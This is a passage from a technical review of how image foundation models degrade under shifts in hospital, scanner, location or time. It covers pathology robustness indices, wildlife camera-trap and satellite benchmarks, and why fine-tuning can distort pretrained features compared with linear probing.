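On Camelyon, DINOv2 has a higher robustness index than most of the pathology encoders in the lower half of Grisi and colleagues' ranking, even though it was not designed for tissue images. Pretraining on slides evidently can teach an encoder to tell hospitals apart. But DINOv2's embeddings also capture less biology. On TCGA, nearest-neighbour classification with them identified the right cancer type for 61% of tiles, compared with 83% for Virchow2, so a team would gain little by choosing DINOv2 for its robustness.

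According to BIFOLD, larger encoders trained on more diverse data did best, along with those trained on images and text together. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) notes that an earlier version of the PathoROB study found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness. But there are large exceptions. Hibou-L was trained on more than a million slides and ranks last on Camelyon, while Midnight-12k was trained on 12,000 and has the highest index on TCGA. Those 12,000 slides all came from TCGA, which probably helps it there, but it also does well on the oesophageal tiles.

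### When hospital and diagnosis go together

A low index shows that an encoder stores the hospital prominently. To find out how much harm this does, the PathoROB researchers trained linear probes on sets of tiles in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly correlated. They kept the size of the training set the same, along with the number of tiles from each class and each hospital, and changed only how these were combined. Grisi and colleagues repeated the experiment with whole slides of prostate biopsies from two hospitals. For 400 slides, split evenly by hospital and by diagnosis, the combinations would be:

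| Correlation (Cramér's V) | Cancer, hospital A | Benign, hospital A | Cancer, hospital B | Benign, hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Cramér's V measures how strongly two categories are associated, from 0, where the hospital carries no information about the diagnosis, to 1, where the hospital fully determines it. At 1, a probe cannot learn from the labels which of the two to predict. The researchers then tested each probe on a balanced set, where knowing the hospital does not help.

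PathoROB reports the average fall in accuracy relative to the accuracy at V = 0. Grisi and colleagues point out that this can hide a complete failure. With two classes, a fall from 60% to 50% and a fall from 95% to 79.2% are both relative losses of about 17%, but only the first probe has dropped to chance. They therefore divide the fall by how far accuracy was above chance at V = 0, which gives losses of 100% and 35%.

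By this measure, averaged over all strengths of correlation, a probe on the slide encoder MOOZY lost 6.5% of its above-chance accuracy on prostate biopsies from the two training hospitals. The loss was 7.8% for PRISM, 18.9% for TITAN and 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath. On biopsies from a separate Middle Eastern collection, MOOZY gained 4.8%, and the others lost between 8% and 13%. The results on this collection are harder to interpret because they combine the effect of the shortcut with the effects of all other differences from the training hospitals' data.

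The encoders with a higher robustness index also lost less when the researchers introduced the shortcut. Across the 20 tile encoders, the rank correlation between the PathoROB index and the size of the loss on familiar hospitals was between 0.86 and 0.92, depending on the dataset. This is good evidence that the index measures something that affects classifiers, at least when the training data contain a shortcut of this kind.

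BIFOLD describes a classifier that had learned to associate one hospital with healthy tissue and then confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile from that hospital as normal. Such a mistake could mean a missed cancer, and average accuracy would not reveal it. Methods such as stain normalization and batch correction reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

Developers have begun to compete on the benchmark. *Atlas 2* (2026) reports that its three encoders are the most robust of those it compared. The company Aignostics helped develop both Atlas 2 and PathoROB, and Grisi and colleagues' comparison does not include Atlas 2, so an outside test would be useful.

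### A margin for every tile

A less obvious weakness of the PathoROB index is that many tiles don't count towards it. On Camelyon, it uses each tile's 11 nearest neighbours, and about nine in ten of these typically share both the tile's class and its hospital. If all 11 do, the tile contributes nothing. Virchow2's Camelyon score is calculated from 31% of the tiles and UNI's from less than 10%, so the index compares the two encoders on different tiles.

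Grisi and colleagues propose a measure that covers every tile, the cross-confounder robustness margin, or CRoMa. For each tile, it searches outwards until it has found the five nearest SO neighbours and the five nearest OS neighbours. If *d*(SO) and *d*(OS) are the average distances to them, the margin is

(*d*(OS) − *d*(SO)) / (*d*(OS) + *d*(SO))

A positive margin means that tiles of the same class from another hospital (SO) are closer than tiles of another class from the same hospital (OS). For example, if the distance is 0.20 for SO and 0.30 for OS, which is one and a half times as far, the margin is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20.

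| Encoder | Median margin, Camelyon | Tiles with a margin of zero or less | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.20 | 12.9% | −0.11 |
| CONCH | 0.20 | 22.5% | −0.20 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.19 | 9.2% | −0.07 |
| UNI | −0.03 | 65.1% | −0.22 |
| Hibou-L | −0.44 | 99.3% | −0.66 |

Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median margin, but CONCH has many more tiles on which the hospital dominates. All 20 encoders had such tiles on all three datasets. If these tiles come mostly from one rare tumour, an encoder that looks robust on average could still cause a hospital serious problems. Grisi and colleagues suggest looking for such patterns but have not yet shown that the margin can be used to find them.

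The new measure ranks encoders much as the PathoROB index does, with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 between the two rankings. On Camelyon, the accuracy of a neighbour vote in identifying the hospital predicts both almost perfectly. A team that only wants to compare a few encoders could therefore start with that simpler test, if it has slides from several hospitals and knows which hospital each slide came from.

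*Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, by Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), introduced another measure, which needs no diagnoses. The researchers used 621 slides of six kinds of skin tumour, 266 from a hospital in Valencia and 355 from one in Granada, which used different makes of scanner. They averaged the tile embeddings of each slide, reduced the averages to two dimensions, and measured how separate the two hospitals' points were. A score of 0 means that the groups overlap, and 1 that they are far apart. Among eight encoders, the scores ranged from 0.03 for KEEP to 0.69 for PLIP, which was trained on pathology images posted on Twitter. The scores had an absolute correlation of 0.89 with the 2025 robustness index.

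The amount of hospital information explained only part of the differences in diagnostic accuracy. Virchow2 was the most accurate encoder, although three others separated the hospitals less. Meseguer and colleagues also compared a trained classifier, which learns how much weight to give each tile, with one that assigns a slide to the diagnosis whose average embedding is most similar to the slide's. The trained classifier was about 12 percentage points more accurate on average, and with the encoder GPFM its accuracy was 81%, against 62% for the other. This fits the earlier contrast between linear probes and similarity searches. But the training data included slides from both hospitals, so the result does not show how well the trained classifier would do at a third.

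### New patients at the same hospital

When accuracy falls on slides from another hospital, the change of hospital may not be the cause. Ebbert and Della Corte's benchmark shows how large the fall can be when only the patient changes. It uses nine prostate slides from nine patients at the same Dutch hospital, and the task is to tell benign tissue from three grades of cancer. The distinction between two of these grades, Gleason patterns 3 and 4, is especially important because it can decide whether a patient has treatment or only regular check-ups.

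The researchers classified tiles by a vote among five neighbours. They took the neighbours first from the same slide, then from the other eight.

| Encoder | Accuracy, same slide | Accuracy, new slide | Slide identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| HistoEncoder | 79.6% | 59.7% | 90.3% |
| UNI | 76.7% | 51.9% | 84.6% |
| Virchow | 71.5% | 50.8% | 80.7% |
| Phikon | 74.6% | 47.7% | 84.6% |
| Virchow2 | 71.8% | 47.2% | 81.0% |

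All seven encoders tested lost at least 19 points on new slides. Their ranking also differed from the one in the hospital comparisons. Virchow2, which led the 2025 study, tied for the lowest accuracy on new slides. HistoEncoder, which was trained only on prostate tissue, was the most accurate, although it also stored the most information about which slide a tile came from. An encoder that stores a lot of information about the source slide can therefore still be the best choice for a task if it captures the biology well enough.

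Nine slides are too few to rank encoders reliably. The slides also contain different mixtures of tissue, so the label distribution shifts from one to the next. On one slide, pattern 4 makes up 280 of 377 tiles, and on another only 37 of 241. Some differences between slides are biological, since tumours differ between patients. Even so, the benchmark is a useful warning for anyone who tests on a random sample of tiles. If tiles from one patient are in both the training and test sets, the result will be too optimistic.

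### Leaving out a hospital or a scanner

The most direct test of how well an encoder will work at a new hospital is to train a classifier on data from some hospitals and test it on another. Akebli and Della Mea (2026) did this with ten frozen encoders in *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*. They compared ordinary cross-validation, where every hospital and scanner appears in training, with tests that left one hospital or scanner out of training at a time.

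Leaving out a hospital or a scanner made almost no difference when ten encoders were used to tell tumours from benign tissue on 499 bowel slides. Every encoder started with an area under the curve (AUC) of at least 0.99, and the AUC fell by at most 0.01. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen tumour slide gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Current encoders can therefore handle new hospitals very well if the task is easy enough.

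Results were much worse on 583 breast slides, where the classifier sorted tiles into four kinds of tissue. Accuracy fell by 3.6 to 8.8 points at a new hospital and by 5.6 to 10.9 points on a new scanner. Most of the trouble was with non-invasive cancer, which is still confined to the ducts or lobules. The table gives the share of these tiles that the classifier mistook for invasive cancer.

| Encoder | Familiar hospitals and scanners | New hospital | New scanner |
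|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 2.8% | 8.2% | 14.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 3.9% | 24.4% | 30.4% |

The distinction affects treatment. It depends on fine detail at the edge of the tumour, which a change in sharpness or contrast may obscure. Dead tissue is easier to recognise, and on average the classifiers were no worse at recognising it at a new hospital.

Akebli and Della Mea conclude that a new scanner reduces performance more than a new hospital does. The difference in accuracy supports this, but their other main measure, the F1 score averaged over four tissue classes, may exaggerate it. The slides from one of the seven scanners contain no tiles of invasive cancer. If the missing class counted as zero for that scanner, that alone would lower the average F1 for invasive cancer by up to 14 points.

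Results were worse on a different task. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) used UNI to recognise how a laboratory had preserved its tissue. Accuracy was 89% on slides from the training hospital's Leica scanner and 81% on TCGA slides from another Leica model. It fell to 56% on slides from a Philips scanner in Augsburg and 50% on slides from a 3DHISTECH scanner in Regensburg.

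The paper attributes the result to the scanners, but Augsburg and Regensburg also have their own laboratories and patients, so the test changed all three at once. Most tests that leave out a hospital have the same problem. So do the robustness indices, because their hospital labels combine differences in staining, scanning and preservation.

Balancing the diagnoses, as PathoROB does, removes only part of the difference between patients. Two hospitals can supply equal numbers of breast tumours and still differ in their patients' ages or in how advanced the tumours are. De Jong and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone can remove information about the hospital from an embedding without also removing some medical information. If one hospital sees more aggressive cancers, the direction in the embedding that identifies the hospital will also partly identify aggressive cancer.

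### The same slides on several scanners

Researchers can isolate the scanner's effect by scanning the same glass slides on different scanners. The tissue, stain and patient stay the same, so any change in the output must come from digitising the slide. Thiringer and colleagues scanned 384 breast cancer slides from a Stockholm hospital on five scanners from three manufacturers. They tested 13 pathology encoders and a ResNet trained on everyday photographs, using classifiers trained on TCGA to predict the tumour's grade and three standard markers.

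Most classifiers had about the same AUC on every scanner, but their probabilities shifted, so the same tumour could get a higher score on one scanner than on another. AUC does not reflect such a shift because it depends only on the order of the scores. In the invented example below, the second scanner lowers every slide's log-odds by 1.

| Slide | Score on scanner A | Score on scanner B |
|---|---|---|
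| Cancer 1 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Cancer 2 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Cancer 3 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Benign 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Benign 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

On each scanner, every cancer scores higher than every benign slide, so the AUC is a perfect 1. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the program finds all three cancers on scanner A and only one on scanner B. A laboratory that replaced its scanner could start to miss cancers even though the AUC from its validation study still held. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026), on programs that identify dividing cells, likewise warns that sensitivity at a fixed cut-off changes when probabilities shift between scanners.

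Something like this may have happened in Regensburg. The AUC for recognising the preservation method there was 0.72, so the scores still held some information about the method, but accuracy was 50% and F1 was 0.66. Giving every slide the same answer would produce almost exactly that accuracy and F1 if the slides were evenly split between two methods.

None of the 14 encoders was reliably robust to the change of scanner, and Thiringer and colleagues found no simple relation between robustness and an encoder's size, age or amount of training data. The encoders trained on images with text seemed the most stable, but they were not among the best at predicting grade and markers. All the slides came from one hospital, which keeps differences between hospitals out of the comparison but also means that the study cannot show whether a change of scanner matters more or less than a change of staining.

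Some systems cope with a new scanner. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* tested a program that looks for a genetic feature of bowel cancer, using the same slides on two scanners. The AUC was 0.88 on both. The scores from the two scanners differed by 0.01 on average and had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.82 for a similar program built on features learned from ImageNet. This agreement is stronger evidence than the matching AUC because it rules out a large overall shift in the scores, but the test covered only two scanners and one task.

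*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of sarcomas and tumours that resemble them, also used slides from a single laboratory. It trained classifiers on images from one of three scanners and tested them on images from an Aperio scanner. Accuracy stayed high with the encoders TITAN and UNI2-h whichever scanner the training images came from, but dropped noticeably with Virchow, CONCH v1.5 and PRISM when those images came from a scanner of another make.

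This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from the hospital measures. In Grisi and colleagues' prostate data, PRISM was the only slide encoder whose embeddings reflected biology more than the hospital, while TITAN's clearly reflected the hospital more. CONCH v1.5 was among the best tile encoders. The tissue and tasks differ, and the sarcoma study had only eight cases of each diagnosis, so either result could be partly chance. But an encoder might also resist staining differences and be sensitive to the scanner. A laboratory about to replace its scanner would learn more by rescanning some of its old slides than by looking up an encoder's robustness index.

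### X-rays and other medical images

Radiology images and photographs of the retina are made without cutting or staining tissue, so their traces come from the device and its settings. How much the device matters depends on the type of image. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) tested neural networks on images from unfamiliar scanners, and performance fell in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset, task and scanner. The losses were largest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and very small for CT.

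The paper suggests that MRI images depend more than CT images on settings that vary between machines. A plausible physical reason is that CT scanners report density on a standard scale, fixed by the values for water and air, whereas brightness in an ordinary MRI image has no common unit. The study is only indirect evidence about foundation models, because it was a broad test of neural networks and did not examine encoders with large-scale medical pretraining. Such an encoder may have been trained on images from enough scanners to ignore the differences, or it may have learned to distinguish the scanners, as many pathology encoders did.

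The effects of patients and equipment are also hard to separate. Hospitals often use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department, so a chest X-ray that looks as if it came from a portable machine is more likely to show disease. Similarly, a specialist eye clinic may use a different retinal camera from a screening programme and usually sees more advanced disease. Researchers could copy the design of the Stockholm study for retinal photographs, because taking a second one with another camera is quick and harmless. Doing the same for chest X-rays would expose patients to extra radiation, which makes it much harder to find out how much the machine alone contributes.

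## Field datasets from wildlife cameras, satellites and different countries

Camera traps are fixed cameras that take a picture when they detect heat or movement. Nobody frames the shot, so the animal may be half out of view, blurred or barely lit, and many pictures contain no animal. Satellite pictures are also unlike most photographs on the web. Both kinds of picture show how well a general encoder works on field images without training on the task.

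### iWildCam and FMoW

Two of the ten WILDS datasets are common tests of this kind. The table gives their sizes as Koh and colleagues first published them.

| | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Camera-trap photographs from several countries | Satellite pictures from over 200 countries |
| Task | 182 classes, one of them "empty" | 62 kinds of building or land use |
| Training images | 129,809 from 243 cameras | 76,863 from 2002 to 2013 |
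| Familiar test images | 8,154 from the same cameras on other days | 11,327 from the same years but other places |
| Shifted test images | 42,791 from 48 new cameras | 22,108 from 2016 to 2018 |
| Main score | Macro F1 | Accuracy in the worst of five world regions |

Macro F1 gives rare species the same weight as common ones. This matters because endangered species are rare and are often the ones ecologists most need to count. For each species, precision *P* is the share of the model's predictions of that species that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of pictures of that species that the model identifies correctly. The F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and macro F1 is the plain average over species. Suppose 95 of 100 pictures show deer and five show lynx. A model that always predicts deer is 95% accurate, but its F1 is 0.97 for deer and 0 for lynx, so its macro F1 is 0.49.

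On iWildCam, the measured drop in performance depends heavily on the score used. When Koh and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, its accuracy fell only from 75.7% on familiar cameras to 71.6% on new ones, but its macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0 on a scale of 100. The two test sets don't contain exactly the same species, which affects macro F1, but Koh and colleagues assigned cameras to them at random and think the gap is too large for this to explain. They suspect that the network learned to associate particular species with particular locations.

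On FMoW, a failure in one region isn't visible in the average accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of a DenseNet, another network pretrained on ImageNet, after fine-tuning on the older pictures.

| Region | Pictures from 2002 to 2013 | Pictures from 2016 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |
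| All pictures | 59.7% | 53.0% |

Accuracy on pictures from Africa was among the highest for the older pictures and by far the lowest for the newer ones. A shortage of training images can't fully explain the drop, because Oceania had few as well. Different class frequencies may explain part of it, since the African pictures show far more single homes and fewer recreational facilities than those from elsewhere. The difficulty of the newer pictures can't fully explain the drop either, because accuracy in the worst region rose to 48.6% when Koh and colleagues replaced half the training images with more recent ones.

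### CLIP before and after fine-tuning

CLIP learned from far more varied images than these two networks, but it still does badly on both datasets without further training. The scores below are for a CLIP encoder of the common ViT-B/16 size and come from *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026). WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, FLYP fine-tunes with CLIP's original matching objective, and SAE-FT limits which features of the embedding may change.

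| Method | iWildCam, familiar cameras (macro F1) | iWildCam, new cameras (macro F1) | FMoW, familiar years (average accuracy) | FMoW, new years (worst region) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4% | 18.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 68.6% | 40.2% |
| WiSE-FT, equal mix | 38.6 | 30.8 | 61.5% | 40.3% |
| WiSE-FT, best mix | 44.8 | 33.1 | 69.2% | 42.1% |
| FLYP | 48.5 | 36.6 | 68.6% | 40.1% |
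| SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 | 69.2% | 42.8% |

Fine-tuning more than triples the score on new cameras and more than doubles accuracy in the worst region, so training on the task helps even in places and years it did not cover. But ordinary fine-tuning still leaves a gap of 11.6 points between familiar and new cameras. The two FMoW columns are harder to compare because one is an average and the other a minimum. In Koh and colleagues' test, the average and the worst region differed by less than two points on the older pictures, so most of the 28-point difference probably comes from the shift.

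The fine-tuned CLIP scores almost the same as Koh and colleagues' ResNet-50 on familiar cameras (47.2 against 47.0) but 4.6 points higher on new ones. The comparison is rough because the training set-ups differ, but it suggests that broader pretraining helped mainly at new locations. The newer fine-tuning methods differ little. SAE-FT's lead over FLYP on new cameras is about the same as the standard deviation of SAE-FT's score between training runs (1.6 points).

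Mixing the original weights back in can restore abilities that fine-tuning has damaged, but only if the original model had them. On the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R, zero-shot CLIP is 77.7% accurate, and fine-tuning on ImageNet lowers this to 71.3%, so there is lost accuracy to restore. On new wildlife cameras, the original model scores 11.0, the fine-tuned one 35.6, and an equal mix of the two 30.8. The best mixes give the fine-tuned model 80% of the weight on iWildCam and 90% on FMoW, and they gain about two points in FMoW's worst region and nothing on iWildCam. Morelli and colleagues took the figures for ordinary fine-tuning from an earlier study, so small differences from those figures may not mean much.

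### From Africa to the United States

A comparison in *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) shows how far CLIP's zero-shot scores on wildlife understate what its embeddings contain. It covers several systems tested on Terra Incognita, a collection of camera-trap pictures from the American Southwest. Some were trained on 230,971 labelled pictures from the Serengeti in Tanzania, and others on 12,313 from Terra Incognita itself.

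| System | Source of labelled pictures | Accuracy, first group of cameras | Accuracy, second group of cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | None | 39.1% | 34.7% |
| CLIP with an adapter | Serengeti | 27.5% | 16.2% |
| WildCLIP-LwF | Serengeti | 43.7% | 40.2% |
| WildIng | Serengeti | 50.1% | 40.0% |
| CLIP with a linear probe | Terra Incognita | 78.1% | 67.2% |
| WildCLIP | Terra Incognita | 91.7% | 84.5% |

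The American training pictures came from the first group of cameras, so the second group was new to every system. Even on the second group, a linear probe on CLIP's embeddings was almost twice as accurate as zero-shot classification. Much of the information needed for classification was already in the embeddings, so the ranger should try a probe before paying to retrain an encoder. WildCLIP, which retrains CLIP's image encoder, was 17 points more accurate than the probe, so the embeddings could also be improved.

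Training on labels from another continent could reduce accuracy. The adapter, a small network trained on top of CLIP, was 84.8% accurate in the Serengeti, and Santamaria and colleagues contrast this with its 16.2% in America. That comparison exaggerates the effect of geography, because the African dataset has 46 classes and the American one has 16, some of which are not among the 46. Even without the adapter, CLIP was only 34.7% accurate on the second group. The adapter scored 12 points below CLIP alone on the first group and 18 points below it on the second, which is a fairer estimate of the harm.

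WildIng tries to avoid this by adding words. A vision-language model writes a description of the animal in each picture, and a text encoder turns it into an embedding. A small trained network then adjusts that embedding. The score for each species is

½ · similarity(picture, species) + ½ · similarity(description, species)

WildIng represents each species by the average embedding of several descriptions generated by ChatGPT, because an animal's stripes or antlers stay the same when the landscape changes. It improved on Long-CLIP, the CLIP variant it is built on, by 7.7 points on the first group of cameras and 2.4 on the second. But with descriptions from Llama, Qwen or Phi, accuracy was below 30% on the first group and below 23% on the second, worse than plain CLIP. Evidently, accuracy can be as sensitive to changes in the text as to changes in the images. Even the best of these results is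 far below that of a simple probe trained with local labels.

### Adapting open models to British wildlife

Sometimes the original model recognises animals well enough but lacks the classes that local users need. DeepFaune, an openly available classifier for European wildlife, has only one class for squirrels, but British conservationists protect red squirrels and try to control grey ones. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, therefore adapted DeepFaune with 45,931 labelled British images in 28 classes. After setting some aside for validation and testing, he had 42,719 cropped animal images for training. He trained a new classifier on the frozen encoder, then fine-tuned the encoder's last four layers as well.

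The test images came from MammalWeb, a British citizen-science project. Fergus scored each model twice, on exact species and on DeepFaune's coarser groups, where "squirrel" is correct for either kind of squirrel. The last column covers only 1,850 images from contributors with no known images in his archive.

| Model | Exact species, 20,212 images | Coarser groups, same images | Coarser groups, separate contributors |
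|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-UK, built on DINOv2 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| DeepFaune-UK, built on DINOv3 | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepFaune 1.5, unadapted, built on DINOv3 | 56.5% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| SpeciesNet, a global model from Google | 59.0% | 73.4% | 79.1% |

Adapting DeepFaune raised its exact-species accuracy by more than 30 points, but almost all of the gain came from the new list of names. On the coarser groups, the unadapted model was as accurate as the British versions or slightly more so, and on the separate contributors' data the three models did not differ significantly.

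This also helps explain why so few labels were enough. With a tenth of the training crops, about 150 per class on average, the DINOv2 version was 88.7% accurate on the coarser groups, compared with 87.9% for the same training method with all the crops. Training took 22 minutes on one graphics card. But DeepFaune had already been trained on European camera-trap pictures, and a team starting from a general encoder may need more labels.

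The models made some serious errors at new sites. On crops from the training sites, the DINOv2 version separated red from grey squirrels almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.99 for each. MammalWeb supplied only three pictures of a red squirrel, all from one sequence, and both British models labelled all three as grey. Three pictures are too few to estimate an error rate, but these mistakes are a reason not to let such a model control a trap for grey squirrels without more testing. The DINOv2 version also labelled 407 roe deer as fallow deer, a species absent from the test set. The DINOv3 version made this mistake 126 times. Both versions reported an animal in 30% of the empty pictures, compared with 11% for the original DeepFaune, mostly because the separate program that finds animals had marked a patch of background.

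### Household objects in different countries

Countries differ in what people own as well as in their landscapes. Dollar Street contains photographs of everyday items in homes around the world, along with each household's income. In 2019, DeVries and colleagues used it in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* to test commercial recognition systems, which did worse on items from poorer households. Some items looked different, such as bar soap instead of a pump bottle, and others appeared in unexpected places, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom. GeoDE, which Ramaswamy and colleagues published in 2023, has about 62,000 photographs of 40 kinds of object from six world regions. People took the photographs specifically for the dataset, so it doesn't depend on which images from each region are on the web.

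Newer encoders score higher on these tests, but differences between households remain. DINOv2 was still clearly less accurate on Dollar Street for African and low-income homes. Tschannen and colleagues report that SigLIP 2 does better than the first SigLIP on both datasets, but a higher average does not show whether the gap between homes has narrowed.

### Conditions that call for adaptation

*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on when a wildlife encoder needs adaptation. They tested BioCLIP 2, an encoder trained on images of living things, at 546 camera traps and gave it the list of species expected at each one. Without training on local pictures, its accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras but only 50 to 80% at another 162. These figures are averages of the accuracy for each species,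 so rare species count as much as common ones.

Jeon and colleagues then chose 20 cameras that covered the range of zero-shot accuracies. At these cameras, they fine-tuned the model on all the labelled pictures so far and tested it on pictures from the next period, usually about a month.

| Method | Average accuracy at 20 cameras |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 75.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on past pictures | 53.2% |
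| Adjusted fine-tuning on past pictures | 82.2% |
| Adjusted fine-tuning on pictures from all periods | 90.4% |

The adjusted method trains only a small set of added weights and corrects for class frequencies. During training, it adds ln(*n*) to the score of each species, where *n* is the number of training pictures of that species. This term already favors common species, so training is less likely to build a preference for them into the weights. The method omits the term when classifying new pictures.

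Adaptation needs to account for how rare some species are, and ordinary fine-tuning can be worse than none. At a typical camera, the two most common species make up about 71% of the pictures, while the two rarest have about 49 pictures between them. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than zero-shot classification at 214 of the 546 cameras, even with training pictures from every period, which largely removes the effect of time. The adjusted method reduced this number to 72.

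Changes in local class frequencies are also well documented, but how much of the performance loss they cause is uncertain. Jeon and colleagues measured these changes by adding up the size of the change in each species' share of the pictures from one period to the next. If deer fall from 80% to 50% and boar rise from 20% to 50%, the result is 0.6. Two of their example cameras averaged 0.12 and 0.77. But vegetation and light change over the same months, and the study does not separate their effects from those of changing species frequencies. Its test sets are also balanced by species, so favoring locally common animals does not improve a model's score, though it could help in practice.

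Fergus's results show that local labels are needed for fine distinctions when the original model has no separate classes. Encoders may also have trouble making such distinctions at new sites, but this is an inference from a few cases, such as the red squirrels and the roe deer.

The effect of unfamiliar viewpoints is also inferred, because none of these studies changed only the viewpoint. Such an effect would fit Tu and colleagues' finding that CLIP models are relatively weak on unusual poses and partly visible objects. The first BioCLIP, trained on 10 million images of organisms, was only 21.1% and 14.5% accurate on the two groups of American cameras, well below ordinary CLIP. Pretraining on the right subjects is evidently not enough. However, lighting, blur or the species names could be responsible as well as the angle.

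These conditions are not yet enough to predict reliably which cameras will need adaptation. Jeon and colleagues found that the model's average confidence at a camera was only moderately related to its accuracy there, with many exceptions. Adapting too early can also make results worse. At eight cameras with more than a year of pictures, a model adapted only on the first quarter of the periods averaged 73.1% on later periods, compared with 76.2% for the unadapted model over the whole span. A model adapted on three quarters of the periods reached 82.7% on the rest. To find out whether adaptation helps, the ranger would therefore need labelled pictures from several seasons, with some of the latest set aside for testing.

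## Fine-tuning experiments: what is gained and what is lost

Fine-tuning improved CLIP's results at new wildlife cameras partly because CLIP did so badly on those pictures beforehand. CLIP starts out much stronger on everyday photographs, so fine-tuning can lower its accuracy more. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet. Its accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2% on ImageNet and from 70.5% to 76.8% on ImageNet-V2, but fell from 89.0% to 79.8% on ImageNet-R and from 77.7% to 65.4% on ImageNet-A.

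Accuracy may fall under distribution shift because the model learned shortcuts from the ImageNet photographs. It can also fall when the training data contain no misleading cues, because fine-tuning changes some of the encoder's features and leaves others unchanged.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compares linear probing with fine-tuning in a model with two linear layers. The encoder multiplies an image *x* by a matrix *B* to get its features, and the classifier multiplies those features by weights *v*, so the output is *v*ᵀ*Bx*. Linear probing adjusts only *v*, while fine-tuning adjusts both *B* and *v*.

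For a training image *x* with correct output *y*, each fine-tuning step changes *B* by a small multiple of

(*y* − *v*ᵀ*Bx*) · *v* *x*ᵀ

Because of the last factor, the step does not change the features of an image *u* orthogonal to *x*, since *x*ᵀ*u* is then zero. Fine-tuning therefore changes features only along directions that occur in the training images. But the same classifier is applied to all images, so as it adjusts to the changed features, it stops fitting the unchanged ones.

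An invented example shows the effect. Each image consists of two numbers, the first measuring how clearly antlers show in daylight and the second how clearly they show in infrared. The correct "deer" score is 3.5 times their sum. The pretrained encoder is already ideal because it adds the two numbers with a weight of 1 each. The classifier multiplies that sum by a single weight, which starts at an arbitrary 0.25. All the ranger's training pictures were taken in daylight and have the form (1, 0).

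| Method | Encoder weights (daylight, infrared) | Classifier weight | Score for a daylight deer (correct: 3.5) | Score for an infrared deer (correct: 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Linear probe | 1, 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 2, 1 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| Probe, then fine-tuning | 1, 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Fine-tuning raises the daylight weight and the classifier weight together until their product is 3.5. With very small steps, the difference between their squares stays constant, so the daylight weight rises from 1 to 2 and the classifier weight from 0.25 to 1.75 (1² − 0.25² = 2² − 1.75²). The infrared weight never changes because no training picture involves it. The new classifier weight therefore works for daylight pictures, where the feature has doubled, but gives the infrared deer only half the correct score. The probe changes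 only the classifier weight, so it has to raise that weight to 3.5 to fit the daylight pictures, which happens to be the right value for infrared too.

The last row shows the remedy Kumar and colleagues propose, which is to train the classifier first and then fine-tune the whole model. In this example, the error is already zero when fine-tuning begins, so the encoder doesn't change.

For the general linear case, they proved that as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the probe's error under a large shift becomes negligible compared with the fine-tuned model's. This holds throughout training, so stopping early does not solve the problem. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better on familiar data because it can correct them. The proof for the remedy is weaker because it covers only perfect features, for which a probe would have been enough.

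### Results on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues then tested real networks on ten shifts, using CLIP for ImageNet and several kinds of encoder for the rest. The last column shows the results of training the classifier before fine-tuning the whole network.

| Training images and shifted test images | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on a close copy (CIFAR-10.1) | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
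| CIFAR-10, tested on another photo collection (STL) | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| 17 animal groups, tested on other members of each group | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| 30 broader groups, tested in the same way | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Sketches, tested on photographs, paintings and clip art | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Satellite pictures of North America, tested on Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
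| ImageNet, average of V2, R, Sketch and A | 48.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
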